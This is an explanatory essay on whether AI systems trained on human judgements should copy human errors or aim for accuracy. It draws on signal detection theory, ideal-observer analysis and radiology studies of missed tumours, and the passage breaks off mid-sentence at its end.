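# Should Aligned AI Systems Reproduce Human Errors or Exceed Human Accuracy?

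## The question and the ideas it rests on

Many AI systems learn from human judgements, and developers often grade them by how well they agree with people. People make mistakes, so the training data and the grades contain mistakes too. A developer has to decide whether the system should give the human answer or the right one on items that people get wrong. Vision scientists have worked since the 1940s on the related question of how much of a person's error was avoidable, and their methods help with this choice.

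Suppose a radiologist reads a chest X-ray and does not report a faint nodule on one lung, a small growth that may be an early cancer. Months later, a biopsy shows a tumour. Such misses are common. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* cites an estimate that radiologists make errors on 33% of abnormal chest exams.

At least three things could have gone wrong. The image may not have held enough information, because the spot looked just like a harmless crossing of blood vessels and most films that look this way come from healthy people. The reader's attention may have wavered, in which case the same reader would have caught the spot the next morning. Or the reader may misjudge spots of this kind every time.

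Which of these errors should a machine copy? It cannot avoid the first, since no reader of the same film, human or machine, could do better on average. Copying the second would mean deliberately adding a lapse that serves no purpose. The third is harder, because a machine trained on this reader's reports repeatedly receives the same wrong answer, and nothing in the reports marks it as wrong.

Eye tracking shows where a radiologist looked, but it does not settle which of the three happened. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes early work by Kundel and Nodine, who recorded where radiologists looked while they searched chest films for nodules. They classed a missed nodule as a search error if the eyes never landed on it, a recognition error if the eyes came within 2.8 degrees of it for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error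 if the eyes stayed longer. About 30% of the errors were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors. These categories do not identify the cause of an error. A radiologist who never looks at the top of the lung may have been tired that day or may skip it on every film, and a long look that ends in the wrong answer may be due to poor judgement or an image too unclear to read.

### Two targets that share a name

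A human-matching target is a training or test goal that rewards agreement with people, even where people are wrong. An accuracy target rewards correct answers, whether or not people agree with them. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, scores agreement with people and accuracy separately. In one task, where the models classify silhouettes, the two scores differ. Agreement is the share of images on which the model gives the most common answer among ten human observers, and accuracy is the share on which it gives the true class.

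Matching human answers and being accurate call for different responses only on images where the usual human answer is wrong. Suppose people are right on 90 images out of 100. A model that mimics people perfectly is then 90% accurate, and a perfectly accurate model agrees with people 90% of the time, so the choice of target matters only for the other ten images. Easy test images can therefore hide the difference entirely. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) warns that models may look well aligned with people on clear images because errors there are rare.

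"Aligned" in that warning means making the same errors as people, and a model can match human accuracy without being aligned in this sense. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more broadly, to mean changing a model with reference to some target. The target comes from observed human behaviour in empirical alignment and from axioms set beforehand in prescriptive alignment. The paper's examples of empirical alignment include reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which people compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer.

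Prescriptive alignment can aim at accuracy, though it doesn't have to, since an axiom can demand politeness instead. "Report what the biopsy would show" is a rule that someone can set in advance, and Rodemann and colleagues count the rule-based rewards for reasoning that trained the language model DeepSeek-R1 as prescriptive. So a developer who trains towards human answers and a developer who trains towards correct ones can both say, with some support from the literature, that they are aligning a model. Rodemann and colleagues oppose empirical alignment before deployment, partly because, they argue, people are better at stating rational principles than at following them. This argument is plausible for choices between gambles but applies less well to the X-ray, because no radiologist can write down axioms for what a tumour looks like.

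### Signal detection

Deciding whether an error came from an image too poor to read or from a careless reader requires an account of how people make decisions from poor evidence. The standard account is signal detection theory, which statisticians and psychologists developed in the early 1950s. Wixted's encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory* (2026) traces its central idea to Gustav Fechner, who published on the measurement of sensation in 1860. Someone who repeatedly compares a 20-gram weight with an 18-gram weight will sometimes judge the lighter one to be heavier. Fechner held that the sensation varies from one lift to the next, so on those occasions the lighter weight does feel heavier and the person is not guessing.

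In the X-ray case the stimulus is the film, and a tumour (the signal) is either present or absent. The theory assumes that the observer reduces all the evidence to a single number, the decision variable, which tends to be higher when a tumour is present. The number also varies for reasons unrelated to tumours, and this variation is the noise. External noise is randomness in the stimulus itself. Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory*, a set of lecture notes built around a radiologist, gives the examples of a smudge on the film and a harmless structure that resembles a tumour. The observer adds internal noise, so a second look at the same film can produce a different number. In the simplest version of the theory, the decision variable follows one bell curve when a tumour is present and another when it is absent, and the two curves overlap and have the same width.

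The observer answers "tumour" when the number is above a cut-off, called the criterion. A "tumour" answer is a hit if there is a tumour and a false alarm if there is none. A "no tumour" answer is a miss if there is a tumour and a correct rejection if there is none. Lowering the criterion produces more hits but also more false alarms, and as long as the curves overlap, no criterion gives all the hits and none of the false alarms.

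Where to set the criterion is partly a question of values. Heeger imagines two doctors with equal training and the same scan. One thinks an early diagnosis is well worth a routine biopsy and says "tumour" readily. The other minds unnecessary surgery more, expects the next check-up to catch anything real, and holds back. They will disagree on many scans although they have the same information. A machine that learns from either doctor's answers picks up both the doctor's skill and the doctor's view of which errors are worse, and the two can't be separated using the answers alone.

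The theory does separate them, with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"): the distance between the peaks of the two curves, divided by their common standard deviation. An experimenter cannot see the curves but can estimate d′ from two observed rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations. Wixted works through a memory test with 25 studied faces and 25 new ones. One participant says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, which gives 84% correct overall and a d′ of 2.0. Another says "old" to 98% of the old faces and half of the new ones. That is only 74% correct, which suggests a worse memory, but d′ is again 2.0. The second participant only says "old" more freely. Comparing a machine with people on percentage correct can mislead in the same way, since a ten-point gap can come entirely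 from the criterion.

Vision scientists use "sensitivity" to mean d′, but doctors use it to mean the hit rate alone, which any reader can raise to 100% by calling every film abnormal.

The best place for the criterion follows from the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of getting a particular value of the decision variable when a tumour is present, divided by the probability of getting that same value when there is none. Put the average healthy film at 0 and the average tumour film at 2, with a standard deviation of 1, so that d′ is 2. A film that scores 1 then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and tells the reader nothing either way. A film that scores 2 has a ratio of about 7.4. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter, derives the rule that gives the best results on average. In terms of the X-ray, it is to answer "tumour" when

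likelihood ratio ≥ (P(no tumour) / P(tumour)) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The first factor on the right makes the reader more reluctant to report a tumour when tumours are rare, and the second makes the reader less reluctant when missing one would do serious harm.

An example shows how strongly these two factors can work against each other. Keep d′ at 2, and suppose that 100 films out of 10,000 contain a tumour. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the rule gives a likelihood ratio of 99, which puts the criterion at about 3.3. A reader who follows it finds about 10 of the 100 tumours and raises about five false alarms. That is about 95 errors, the fewest possible, but 90 of them are missed cancers. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the two factors cancel and the criterion drops to 1. The reader now finds 84 of the tumours but raises nearly 1,600 false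 alarms. Both readers extract the same information from the films, so an accuracy target for a task like this is incomplete unless it specifies how bad each kind of error is.

Landy points out that radiologists and airport baggage screeners look for rare targets, where a miss can have serious consequences, and cites evidence that people place the criterion badly when one state is much more common than the other. A misplaced criterion produces a systematic error, which recurs on the same kind of film and does not average out over repetitions.

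### The ideal observer and the Bayes error

An ideal observer is a hypothetical decision maker that performs a defined task as well as the available information allows. To specify one, according to Kersten and Mamassian (2009), in *Ideal Observer Theory*, a researcher needs a description of how states of the world give rise to the data, a statement of the task that includes what each error costs, and the decision rule that keeps the average cost lowest. (Moral philosophers use "ideal observer" for a different idea, a fully informed and impartial judge whose approval settles what is right.)

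Ideal observers make errors. Kersten and Mamassian use the example of a light switch with two settings, "high" and "low". The observer cannot see the switch and must judge its setting from one measurement of the light. The light fluctuates, so "low" sometimes gives a brighter reading than "high". If the probability of "high" for some reading is 70%, the ideal observer answers "high" and will be wrong 30% of the time, because answering "low" would be wrong 70% of the time. Choosing the more probable setting for every reading minimizes the total number of errors, but that total is almost never zero.

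The Bayes error is the ideal observer's error rate when all errors count equally. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) defines it as the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve on a task, and notes that even a perfect predictor cannot avoid it when the data leave the answer uncertain. With two possible answers, it is the probability of the less likely answer given the image, averaged over all images. For two equally common states and a d′ of 2, it is about 16%.

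The Bayes error for the 10,000 films above is just under 1%, which sounds much better mostly because tumours are rare. A program that answered "no tumour" to everything would be wrong on exactly 1%. Ushio and colleagues also criticise the error rate as a measure when one class is rare, and use measures that weigh the two classes separately. The Bayes error is also a property of the image, not the disease. A second scan of the same patient can lower it by adding information, and shrinking the picture can raise it.

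In *Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations*, Geisler (1989) uses the ideal observer to model the physical factors that limit human performance, not the performance itself. Only a mistake in the physics or the calculation can refute the model, so it still holds when people do worse than the ideal observer. A large gap between the two is a finding about people. Vision scientists often express this gap as an efficiency, the squared ratio of the human d′ to the ideal observer's d′.

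The gap between human and ideal performance is sometimes small. *Characterizing the Effects of Stimulus and Neural Variability on Perceptual Performance* (Geisler, Burge and colleagues, 2014) describes a task in which an observer sees two short pieces of contour on either side of a covering surface and judges whether they belong to the same contour. The ideal observer uses measurements of how real contours run in photographs of natural scenes. It gets 87% right, and its errors come entirely from the stimuli. People get 83% right, so they make 17 errors in every hundred judgments where the best possible observer makes 13. Anyone who saw only the human score might attribute all 17 to weak eyesight or poor attention.

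If the missed nodule was of this sort, the ideal observer would also have answered "no tumour", and the answer that matches the human would be the same as the most accurate one achievable on that film. To show that the miss was of this sort, someone would have to compute the ideal observer for chest films. The computation was manageable for the contours because, at a given distance between the two pieces, only the direction from one piece to the other and the difference in their orientation mattered. The statistics of whole natural images are far more complex and, as Geisler and colleagues acknowledge, generally unknown.

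## Measuring how much of human error lies in the stimulus

Researchers who want an exact ideal observer usually make their own images so that they know the statistics. In the simplest case, the observer has to say whether a pattern, such as a faint square, is present in white noise. The observer knows what the pattern looks like and where it would appear. White noise adds an independent random amount to the brightness of each pixel.

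Let sᵢ be the amount by which the pattern brightens pixel i, and let gᵢ be the brightness of that pixel in the noisy image, measured from the average background. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the pattern is absent, the probability of getting this particular image is proportional to exp(−Σgᵢ²/2σ²). If the pattern is present, it is proportional to exp(−Σ(gᵢ − sᵢ)²/2σ²). Dividing the second expression by the first gives the likelihood ratio, and the logarithm of that ratio is

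log likelihood ratio = Σsᵢgᵢ/σ² − Σsᵢ²/2σ²

The last term is the same for every image, so the ideal observer needs only the sum Σsᵢgᵢ. To get it, multiply the brightness of each pixel by the pattern's value at that pixel and add up the results. Vision scientists call this template matching. The sum averages zero when the pattern is absent and Σsᵢ² when it is present, and in both cases its standard deviation is σ√(Σsᵢ²). Since d′ is the distance between the two averages in units of the standard deviation,

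d′ = √(Σsᵢ²)/σ

The numerator of this fraction is the length of the pattern, treated as a vector of pixel values, and its square is the signal energy. The pattern's shape makes no difference, so a small bright spot and a large dim square with the same energy are equally easy for the ideal observer. In many X-ray images, however, the noise in neighbouring pixels is correlated. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* (Abbey and Eckstein, 2014) gives the rule for that case, which is to multiply the pattern by the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix before using it as a template.

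Suppose the pattern raises each of 100 pixels by 0.2σ. One pixel alone gives a d′ of only 0.2. The whole pattern has a length of √(100 × 0.04) = 2 noise units, so the ideal d′ is 2.0. In a two-interval choice, the observer sees two noisy images in turn and says which one contains the pattern. The proportion correct is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the bell curve into a proportion. The ideal observer gets 92% right. A person with a d′ of 1.4 gets 84% right and has an efficiency of (1.4/2.0)², or 0.49.

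Squaring the ratio gives the fraction of the pixels that an ideal observer would need to do as well as this person, here 49 of the 100. An ideal observer that saw every pixel would also match this person if the pattern were faded to 70% of its contrast, because d′ grows in proportion to contrast and 0.7² is 0.49. Most experiments use contrast, finding the level at which a person reaches a fixed score and the level at which the ideal observer reaches the same score, then squaring the ratio of the ideal contrast to the human one.

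In this example the ideal observer makes 8 errors in a hundred choices and the person makes 16, so the noise in the images accounts for half of the person's error rate. This share is close to the efficiency only by coincidence. If the contrast doubles and the efficiency stays at 0.49, the ideal observer makes about 2 errors in a thousand choices and the person about 24, so about nine-tenths of the person's error rate is avoidable.

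The calculation splits error rates but doesn't identify which individual errors the noise in the stimulus forced. Suppose the person computes the same sum as the ideal observer and then adds some random internal noise. Over 1,000 choices at the original contrast, the ideal observer makes about 79 errors and the person about 161, but both are wrong on only about 52 of the same trials. On the other 27 trials the ideal observer gets wrong, the person's internal noise happens to push the answer the right way. A developer can therefore use the two rates to estimate how far a perfect machine would lower the human error rate, but not to sort individual wrong answers into forced and avoidable ones.

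### Objects, words and simulated scans

People fail to use most of the available information when they have to recognise something complex. In *Human Efficiency for Recognizing 3-D Objects in Luminance Noise*, Tjan, Braje and colleagues (1995) rendered a wedge, a cone, a cylinder and a pyramid from eight viewpoints each, making 32 images. On every trial the observer saw one image in noise for one second and pressed one of four buttons to name the object. The ideal observer stores all 32 images as templates. It calculates how probable the noisy image would be under each template, weights each result by how often that view occurs, adds up the eight results for each object and picks the object with the largest total. No formula gives the ideal observer's score, so the researchers estimated it by simulation.

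Efficiency averaged 7.8% for small silhouettes, 4.5% for large silhouettes, 3.3% for shaded objects and 2.7% for line drawings. People needed about three to six times as much contrast as the ideal observer to get 79% right. At that contrast the ideal observer would hardly ever be wrong, so nearly all of the human errors, 21 in every hundred trials, were avoidable. Human scores alone could not have shown this. People also used nearly three times as large a share of the information in small silhouettes as in line drawings, but they needed about the same contrast for both because small silhouettes hold less information at a given contrast. Judged by human scores alone, the two would look equally hard.

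The only two participants were authors who were well practised at the task, so inexperience does not explain the low figures. Tjan and colleagues compare these figures with efficiencies of 30–60% that other researchers had found for some simpler visual tasks. They attribute the difference mainly to the size of the objects, uncertainty about where each object was, and difficulty detecting the objects. The same two observers reached efficiencies of 12.5% to 16.3% with single letters, close to what the vision scientist Denis Pelli and his colleagues had measured.

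People are even less efficient with whole words. *Seeing and Hearing a Word* (Dubois, Poeppel and Pelli, 2013) reports an efficiency of about 20% for detecting a small patch of stripes and about 1% for identifying a four-letter word. At 1%, a reader needs ten times as much contrast as the ideal observer. The ideal observer needs the same energy for a word of any length because it matches the whole word to a template, but people needed energy nearly in proportion to the number of letters, as if they had to detect the parts separately. Efficiency was almost inversely proportional to visual complexity (perimeter squared divided by ink area) across scripts and fonts from Braille to Chinese, and across English words of up to 17 letters.

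The same people combined evidence well when they saw and heard a word at the same time. Dubois and colleagues argue that the brain combines cues efficiently only when it treats them as aspects of one object, and that it treats neighbouring letters as separate objects. Their survey of 23 papers fits this idea, though in most cases they had to guess whether the observers had perceived one object or two.

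A fluent reader makes almost no mistakes with clear print, even at 1% efficiency, because the print has far more contrast than reading requires. Low efficiency causes errors when information is scarce, as in a faint or noisy scan. People are much more efficient at finding simple targets of the kind that matter in medicine. Abbey and Eckstein asked five people to find a soft round blob in four textures of noise, some of them similar to the background in X-ray images. Efficiency was 35–59% when people knew where the blob would be. It rose to 63–82% when the blob could be anywhere in a square region and they had to point to it, and to 78–92% when they also had to decide whether it was there.

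The tasks with an unknown location are harder for both people and the ideal observer, and efficiency measures only the person's extra loss. White noise gave the lowest efficiencies. People performed better when the white-noise images were filtered to give the noise a texture more like that of natural scenes. The filter added no information, and an ideal observer could undo it. A better display can therefore prevent some avoidable errors while a person still makes the decision.

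Searching through a three-dimensional scan brings another kind of loss. Lago, Abbey and Eckstein (2020), in *Foveated Model Observers for Visual Search in 3D Medical Images*, compared people with several model observers, which are programs that stand in for readers of medical images. Students scrolled through simulated 100-slice volumes of noise with no time limit. The target was either a tiny sharp sphere, like the specks of calcium that can signal breast cancer, or a larger soft blob, like a mass. Average human efficiencies ranged from 0.37 to 0.83, so people needed roughly 10% to 64% more contrast to match the ideal observer.

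A whole volume contains more information about the target than one slice does, and the ideal observer did better with the volume for both kinds of target. People also did better for the mass, but significantly worse for the speck. Eye tracking showed that they missed most of the specks in the volumes without looking at them, which makes these search errors in Kundel and Nodine's sense. The ideal observer's results add evidence that the volumes held enough information to do better, which eye tracking alone could not provide. Results from students viewing artificial noise are weak evidence about hospital practice, but Lago and colleagues mention preliminary results in which radiologists viewing simulated breasts showed the same steep drop for small targets.

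People also make poor use of neighbouring slices. *Comparative observer effects in 2D and 3D localization tasks* (Abbey, Lago and Eckstein, 2021) averaged the noise around the spots where people had wrongly clicked, to show what sort of pattern attracted them. The pattern for volumes was much like the one for single slices, with little weight on the slices to either side. For large targets, which stretched over eleven slices, efficiency was lower in volumes than in single slices. For small targets it was higher in volumes, which is hard to reconcile with the missed specks. But in the later study the target was always present, the region to search was smaller, and people took about nine times as long over a volume as over a slice. Efficiency on one search task may therefore be a poor guide to efficiency on another.

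### Where to measure the available information

These experiments measure the information in the image on the screen, but some of it is lost at the front of the eye. Geisler accounted for this by calculating how well an ideal observer could do with the information available at each successive stage of the eye, a method he called sequential analysis.

Geisler's analysis starts from the randomness of light. Light arrives in separate packets called photons, and the number that a receptor absorbs varies from one flash to the next even if the lamp is perfectly steady. An image therefore contains external noise even when no one has added any. In his model of the eye, the lens absorbs some of the light and blurs the rest, and each receptor collects light over a small area. Geisler computed how well an observer could do with the light at the surface of the eye, and how well with only the photons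 that the receptors absorb. The difference shows how much information is lost in between. He could also add the causes of loss one by one to see how much each contributed.

Geisler tried this on the detection of faint stripes, which people find harder to see when the stripes are fine than when they are coarse. He used measurements that he, Martin Banks and Patrick Bennett had published in 1987, in which two people looked at patches of 5 to 40 stripes per degree of visual angle at three light levels. As the stripes got finer, the ideal observer at the receptors lost sensitivity in almost exactly the same way as the two people did, so the drop over this range can be explained without any limit in the brain. Below about 3 stripes per degree, human sensitivity also falls but the ideal observer's does not, so the loss there must come from later processing.

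The two people were still 20 to 30 times less sensitive than the ideal observer. Geisler had to cut the ideal observer's light to about 0.16% to bring it down to their level. That is an efficiency of 0.16% for seeing stripes, compared with the 20% that Dubois and colleagues give. The patches differed, and so did the noise that limited performance. Geisler notes that strong noise on a screen can overwhelm the randomness of light and the losses in the eye, and that the remaining gap may then reflect losses in the brain. An efficiency is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what noise was present and where the ideal observer was placed.

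This matters when comparing people and machines, because a program that reads an image file has no lens or receptors. The file may perfectly record a fine texture that the eye blurs away. No one with human eyes can avoid the resulting error, but a machine can. One should therefore place the ideal observer at the receptors to find out whether a radiologist could have done better with the same display, and at the file to find out whether a machine could have done better.

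### Images without a formula

For photographs and real scans, nobody can write down the probability of each possible image, so template matching has no obvious replacement. One approach is to build an image-computable ideal observer, which computes an estimate from pixels using an explicit model of each step. The review *Image-Computable Ideal Observers for Tasks with Natural Stimuli* describes recent progress on such models, but reports that most of what vision scientists have learned from ideal observers comes from relatively simple tasks and stimuli.

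Another approach is to train a neural network as an estimate of the ideal observer. *Application of learned ideal observers for estimating task-based performance bounds* (Li, Villa and colleagues, 2024) did this for simulated breast scans. The researchers generated varied slices of breast tissue, inserted a lesion into some and simulated the measurements a CT scanner would make. They then trained a network to output the probability that a lesion was present, using a penalty that is lowest on average when the output equals the true probability given the data. That probability increases with the likelihood ratio, so a network that got it exactly right would be the ideal observer. The researchers added layers until another layer reduced the penalty by less than 1%, and they checked the method on cases simple enough to have an exact answer.

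A CT scanner measures X-rays from many angles, and a program reconstructs a picture from those measurements. No reader of the picture can outperform an ideal observer of the raw measurements. Li and colleagues compared a conventional reconstruction method with one that used a neural network. The neural network's pictures scored better on the usual measures of image quality, but the estimated ideal observer detected lesions less accurately in them. A human or machine reading such a picture could miss a lesion that was detectable in the raw measurements.

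A trained network only approximates an ideal observer. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, point out that it is not guaranteed to reach the lowest possible error, since someone may develop a better network. They add that people outperform these networks on many tasks, which suggests that the approximation is often poor.

The comparison can therefore show that some human errors are avoidable, but not that the rest are unavoidable. Suppose a network gets 95% right on a large set of new images and people get 90%. The Bayes error is then at most about 5%, and at least half of the human error rate is avoidable. But if the network also gets 90%, we can't conclude that the remaining errors are unavoidable, because people and the network may both be missing information that a better network would find. If people score higher, we learn only that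 the network is not ideal.

The measurement also depends on where the correct answers come from. Li and colleagues knew which scans contained a lesion because they had put it there. If a network were trained in the same way on radiologists' reports, its output would approach the probability that a radiologist reports a lesion rather than the probability that the scan contains one.

### What "ideal" takes for granted

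An observer is ideal only for a particular task. The ideal observer of Tjan and colleagues had an exact copy of each of the 32 images it could be shown. A person who did not know the set would face a harder task, and comparing the two would make that missing knowledge look like a limit of the person's vision. To avoid this, the two human observers handled cardboard models of the objects, studied every view beforehand and saw all the views again before each block of trials.

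The ideal observer also requires prior probabilities, meaning how common each possibility is before anyone sees the image. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets these. Geisler warns that for most real-world tasks, measuring the available information is enormously more complicated and may be impossible, partly because nobody knows the priors. Yuille and Kersten add that one reason exact ideal observers usually outperform people by a wide margin is that the ideal observer is given the process that generated the images, while human vision is adapted to natural situations. Some of people's shortfall in an experiment may therefore come from visual habits that serve them well outside it.

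The scoring rule also matters, even in a task as simple as pointing at a blob. Abbey and Eckstein counted a click as correct if it landed within 5 pixels of the blob's centre. Their ideal observer therefore chose the point most likely to be within 5 pixels of the centre, which need not be the most probable location of the centre itself. Under a stricter rule, it could have clicked elsewhere on the same image.

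The best criterion for reporting a tumour depends on how common tumours are. A radiologist who moves from a screening programme to a clinic with many more tumours, and keeps the old criterion, will miss some that the ideal observer would report. An efficiency calculated from d′ does not account for these misses, so a developer who wants to count all avoidable errors has to compare error rates too.

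## Splitting the human shortfall into random and systematic error

We can't tell from an efficiency of 0.49 alone whether a person is using the right method with a noisy visual system or a poor method very reliably. Pooling several answers to the same image removes much of the error from internal noise but none of the error from a poor method. Vision scientists try to separate the two causes by adding noise to the images or showing the same images twice.

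### Adding noise to the images

An ideal observer could detect an extremely faint pattern on a blank screen, because no noise hides it. People need a stronger pattern, as if their visual system added a fixed amount of noise to every image. Vision scientists call this the equivalent noise. To measure it, an experimenter adds known amounts of noise to the screen and, at each level, finds the person's threshold, which is the signal energy the pattern needs for the person to reach a d′ of 1.

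Let N be the power of the added noise (σ² in the white-noise formula above) and E the threshold energy. The ideal observer's d′ is √(E/N), so its threshold is simply E = N. Human thresholds also lie on a straight line, but a higher one, which Legge, Kersten and Burgess (1987), in *Contrast discrimination in noise*, write as

E = (N + Neq)/J

Neq is the equivalent noise, and J is the sampling efficiency, which measures how well the person uses the information in the image. A person who sums light over too large an area collects extra noise, and one who sums it over too small an area loses part of the pattern, so both have a J below 1.

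Suppose two people each need 2 units of energy on a blank screen, so a test on a blank screen alone would show no difference between them. With 4 units of added noise, the first person needs 6 units of energy and the second needs 10. The first person's line rises by 4 over 4 units of noise, so its slope is 1, J is 1 and Neq is 2. This person uses the image perfectly but has a noisy visual system. The second person's line has a slope of 2, so J is 0.5 and Neq is 1. This person has half as much internal noise as the first but wastes half the information.

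Pelli and Farell (1999) point out in *Why use noise?* that two thresholds are enough to determine the line, provided that the added noise at least doubles the threshold. They also show that equivalent noise and efficiency can vary independently. An observer had about the same equivalent noise when detecting a letter as when identifying one, but was ten times as efficient at identifying it.

In 1981, Arthur Burgess, Robert Wagner, Robert Jennings and Horace Barlow found that people can come close to the ideal observer. Their observers looked for a small increase in the contrast of a faint patch of stripes, in still noise and with no time limit. Overall efficiency was 0.70 ± 0.07, and it rose to 0.83 ± 0.15 after a correction for internal noise. Overall efficiency equals J × N/(N + Neq), where J is the corrected efficiency, N is the power of the noise on the screen and Neq is the power of the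 internal noise. The two figures therefore imply that Neq was about a fifth of N. The observers needed 43% more signal energy than the ideal observer, and would have needed about 20% more without internal noise, so internal noise accounts for roughly half of the excess and other inefficiencies for the rest. But the margin of ±0.15 is wide enough that almost all of the loss could have come from either source.

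A low J does not prove that a person makes systematic errors. *Efficiency of graphical perception* (Legge, Gu and Luebker, 1989) tested two observers who briefly saw two sets of numbers and judged which came from a distribution with the higher mean. Their efficiency was above 50% when the numbers appeared as dots on a scatterplot. With tables of digits it was much lower, and it fell almost in inverse proportion to the number of entries, as if the observers read a few entries and ignored the rest. J is low both for someone who always reads the top few entries, and so makes the same error whenever the same table comes up, and for someone who reads a different few each time, whose errors on that table vary. Internal noise that grows with the noise on the screen also lowers J, because it makes the line steeper.

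### Showing the same images twice

The double-pass method tests directly whether errors recur. The experimenter runs a block of noisy trials and then repeats the same images without telling the observer. Agreement is the share of trials on which the observer answers the same way twice. Burgess and Colborne showed in 1988 how to calculate the ratio of internal to external noise from agreement and accuracy. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* (Murray, Patel and Yee, 2015) sets out the calculation.

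In the earlier example, a person gets 84% of two-interval choices right where the ideal observer gets 92%. If internal noise explains the whole gap, the person will give the same answer on about 80% of the repeated trials, and only about 63 of the 161 errors in the first 1,000 trials will recur. If the gap comes entirely from a faulty method with no internal noise, the person will repeat every answer, including all 161 errors. Agreement between 80% and 100% suggests a mixture of the two.

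Even an ideal observer repeats its errors when it sees the same noisy images again, so the stimulus may have forced an error that a person repeats. Agreement between a person's repeated responses to the same images separates random error from the rest, but an experimenter also needs the ideal observer's score to divide the remaining error into forced and systematic error.

The random part can be large. According to Murray and colleagues, the ratio of internal to external noise, in standard deviations, typically ranges from 0 to 2. At a ratio of 1, removing the internal noise would double the person's efficiency. A developer could get a similar measurement for radiologists by mixing films they had already read into their work weeks later, although a radiologist who had become more cautious in the meantime would look noisier than they are.

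### Probability matching

Some of the inconsistency might come from the way people choose an answer. Suppose the evidence gives a spot a 70% chance of being a tumour, and both kinds of error are equally bad. Someone who always answers "tumour" in such cases would be right 70% of the time. Someone who matches probabilities also estimates the chance correctly, but answers "tumour" only 70% of the time, and so is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases.

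Murray and colleagues used the double-pass method to test for matching. Three practised observers each made nearly 10,000 judgements about the order in which a black and a white blob appeared in noise. People who match are least consistent when the evidence is weak, because they then answer almost at random. If the observers were matching, the apparent ratio of internal to external noise should have doubled, from 0.93 to 1.89, as accuracy fell from 75% to 58%. It stayed roughly constant for all three observers.

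Probability matching also limits efficiency to 44% when 69% of answers are correct, even for someone who is otherwise perfect. Murray and colleagues contrast this with the 83% from the 1981 experiment, which was corrected for internal noise. That correction could also remove some of the effect of matching, so the uncorrected 70% is the fairer comparison, but it too is well above the limit.

The evidence against matching is weaker for beginners, because results from 21 inexperienced observers ruled out pure matching but not matching combined with internal noise. Murray and colleagues also suspect that matching is more likely when people see the stimulus clearly and the categories overlap. A sharp image of a spot that could be benign or malignant is closer to that case than a blob in noise. But Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014) also rejected matching in *On the Origins of Suboptimality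 in Human Probabilistic Inference*, and attributed the variability in their data mainly to noisy estimates of the prior and a noisy decision process.

### Noise or wrong inference?

*Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (Beck, Ma and colleagues, 2012) argues that neuroscientists blame internal noise for variability that mostly comes from faulty inference. In its example, a politician hires two polling companies to measure a steady approval rating of 60%. One company asks 900 people a week and the other asks 100. The best estimate gives the larger poll a weight of 0.9 and varies from week to week with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. A politician who does not know the sample sizes and takes a plain average gets a standard deviation of 2.6 points, no better than a single poll of 360 people. The extra variation looks like noise, even though the same two poll results always produce the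 same average.

A double-pass experiment would detect this mistake, because repeating the polls would repeat the answer. In another of their simulations, a detector judges the tilt of a patch of stripes, with a little noise in each pixel to represent noise in the eye. When the detector uses a template for stripes of the wrong width, its output has a standard deviation 54 times as large as with the right template. The pixel noise changes on every presentation, so the detector's answers to the same patch vary. The double-pass method would therefore class its errors as random, although a better template would nearly eliminate them. This means double-pass results can understate how much human error a better method would remove.

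Beck and colleagues expect faulty inference to matter most in complex tasks. Noise that is independent from neuron to neuron averages out over a large population, but adding neurons does not correct a wrong weighting. Complex tasks also force the brain to approximate, because nobody has a full description of, for example, what cars can look like, and exact calculation often takes too long. The low efficiencies that Tjan and colleagues found for objects fit this view. So does *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives* by Yeon and Rahnev (2020), which reports that most of the sensory information is lost before the decision when people choose among several options. The averaging argument covers only independent noise, though, and a lapse of attention presumably affects many neurons at once.

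Later work supports part of the argument. The Drugowitsch Lab (2016) reports that variability in behaviour comes mainly from probabilistic inference, not from sensory noise or random choice of action. This finding leaves open whether the inference is wrong or merely imprecise, and *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* criticises a series of earlier studies for being unable to distinguish the two. Random noise can also cause systematic error. Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, argue that people allow for noise in their senses but not for the noise they add when combining several pieces of information, which biases their judgements.

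Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, reviewed eight kinds of departure from ideal performance, including a preference for a particular answer. They reanalysed an experiment in which 17 people judged the tilt of stripes on four different days, and found a significant bias towards one answer in 57 of the 68 sessions. Each person's bias was fairly stable from day to day. The group average in such experiments is usually close to unbiased, so the biases of different people largely cancel. Other errors tend to go in the same direction for most people. When one stimulus becomes more common or more profitable to report, people usually move their criterion the right way but not far enough, and a majority vote would keep that error.

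Rahnev and Denison end their review by proposing that researchers stop asking whether perception is optimal and instead build detailed models of how people decide. Whether it is optimal depends on what the researcher assumes about the observer's noise, prior and cost function. For example, someone who reports too few faint signals may feel that a false alarm is a kind of lie, and may be choosing well given that feeling.

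Stocker, in *Credo for optimality*, agrees that the label is of little use for comparing models but replies that the search for optimal behaviour produced many of them. Wyart (2018) thinks it is worth working out what kind of shortfall people have, and recommends measuring how consistent their decisions are to separate the predictable part of the shortfall from the unpredictable part. A developer needs this separation because a machine can learn to reproduce a predictable error.

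### Biases that suit a noisy observer

Some systematic errors are the best that a noisy observer can do. People who estimate lengths or durations tend to give answers too close to the middle of the range, an effect called regression to the mean. It follows from combining a noisy measurement with knowledge of what is usual. If both have bell-shaped distributions, the best estimate is a weighted average, which Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) use in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*:

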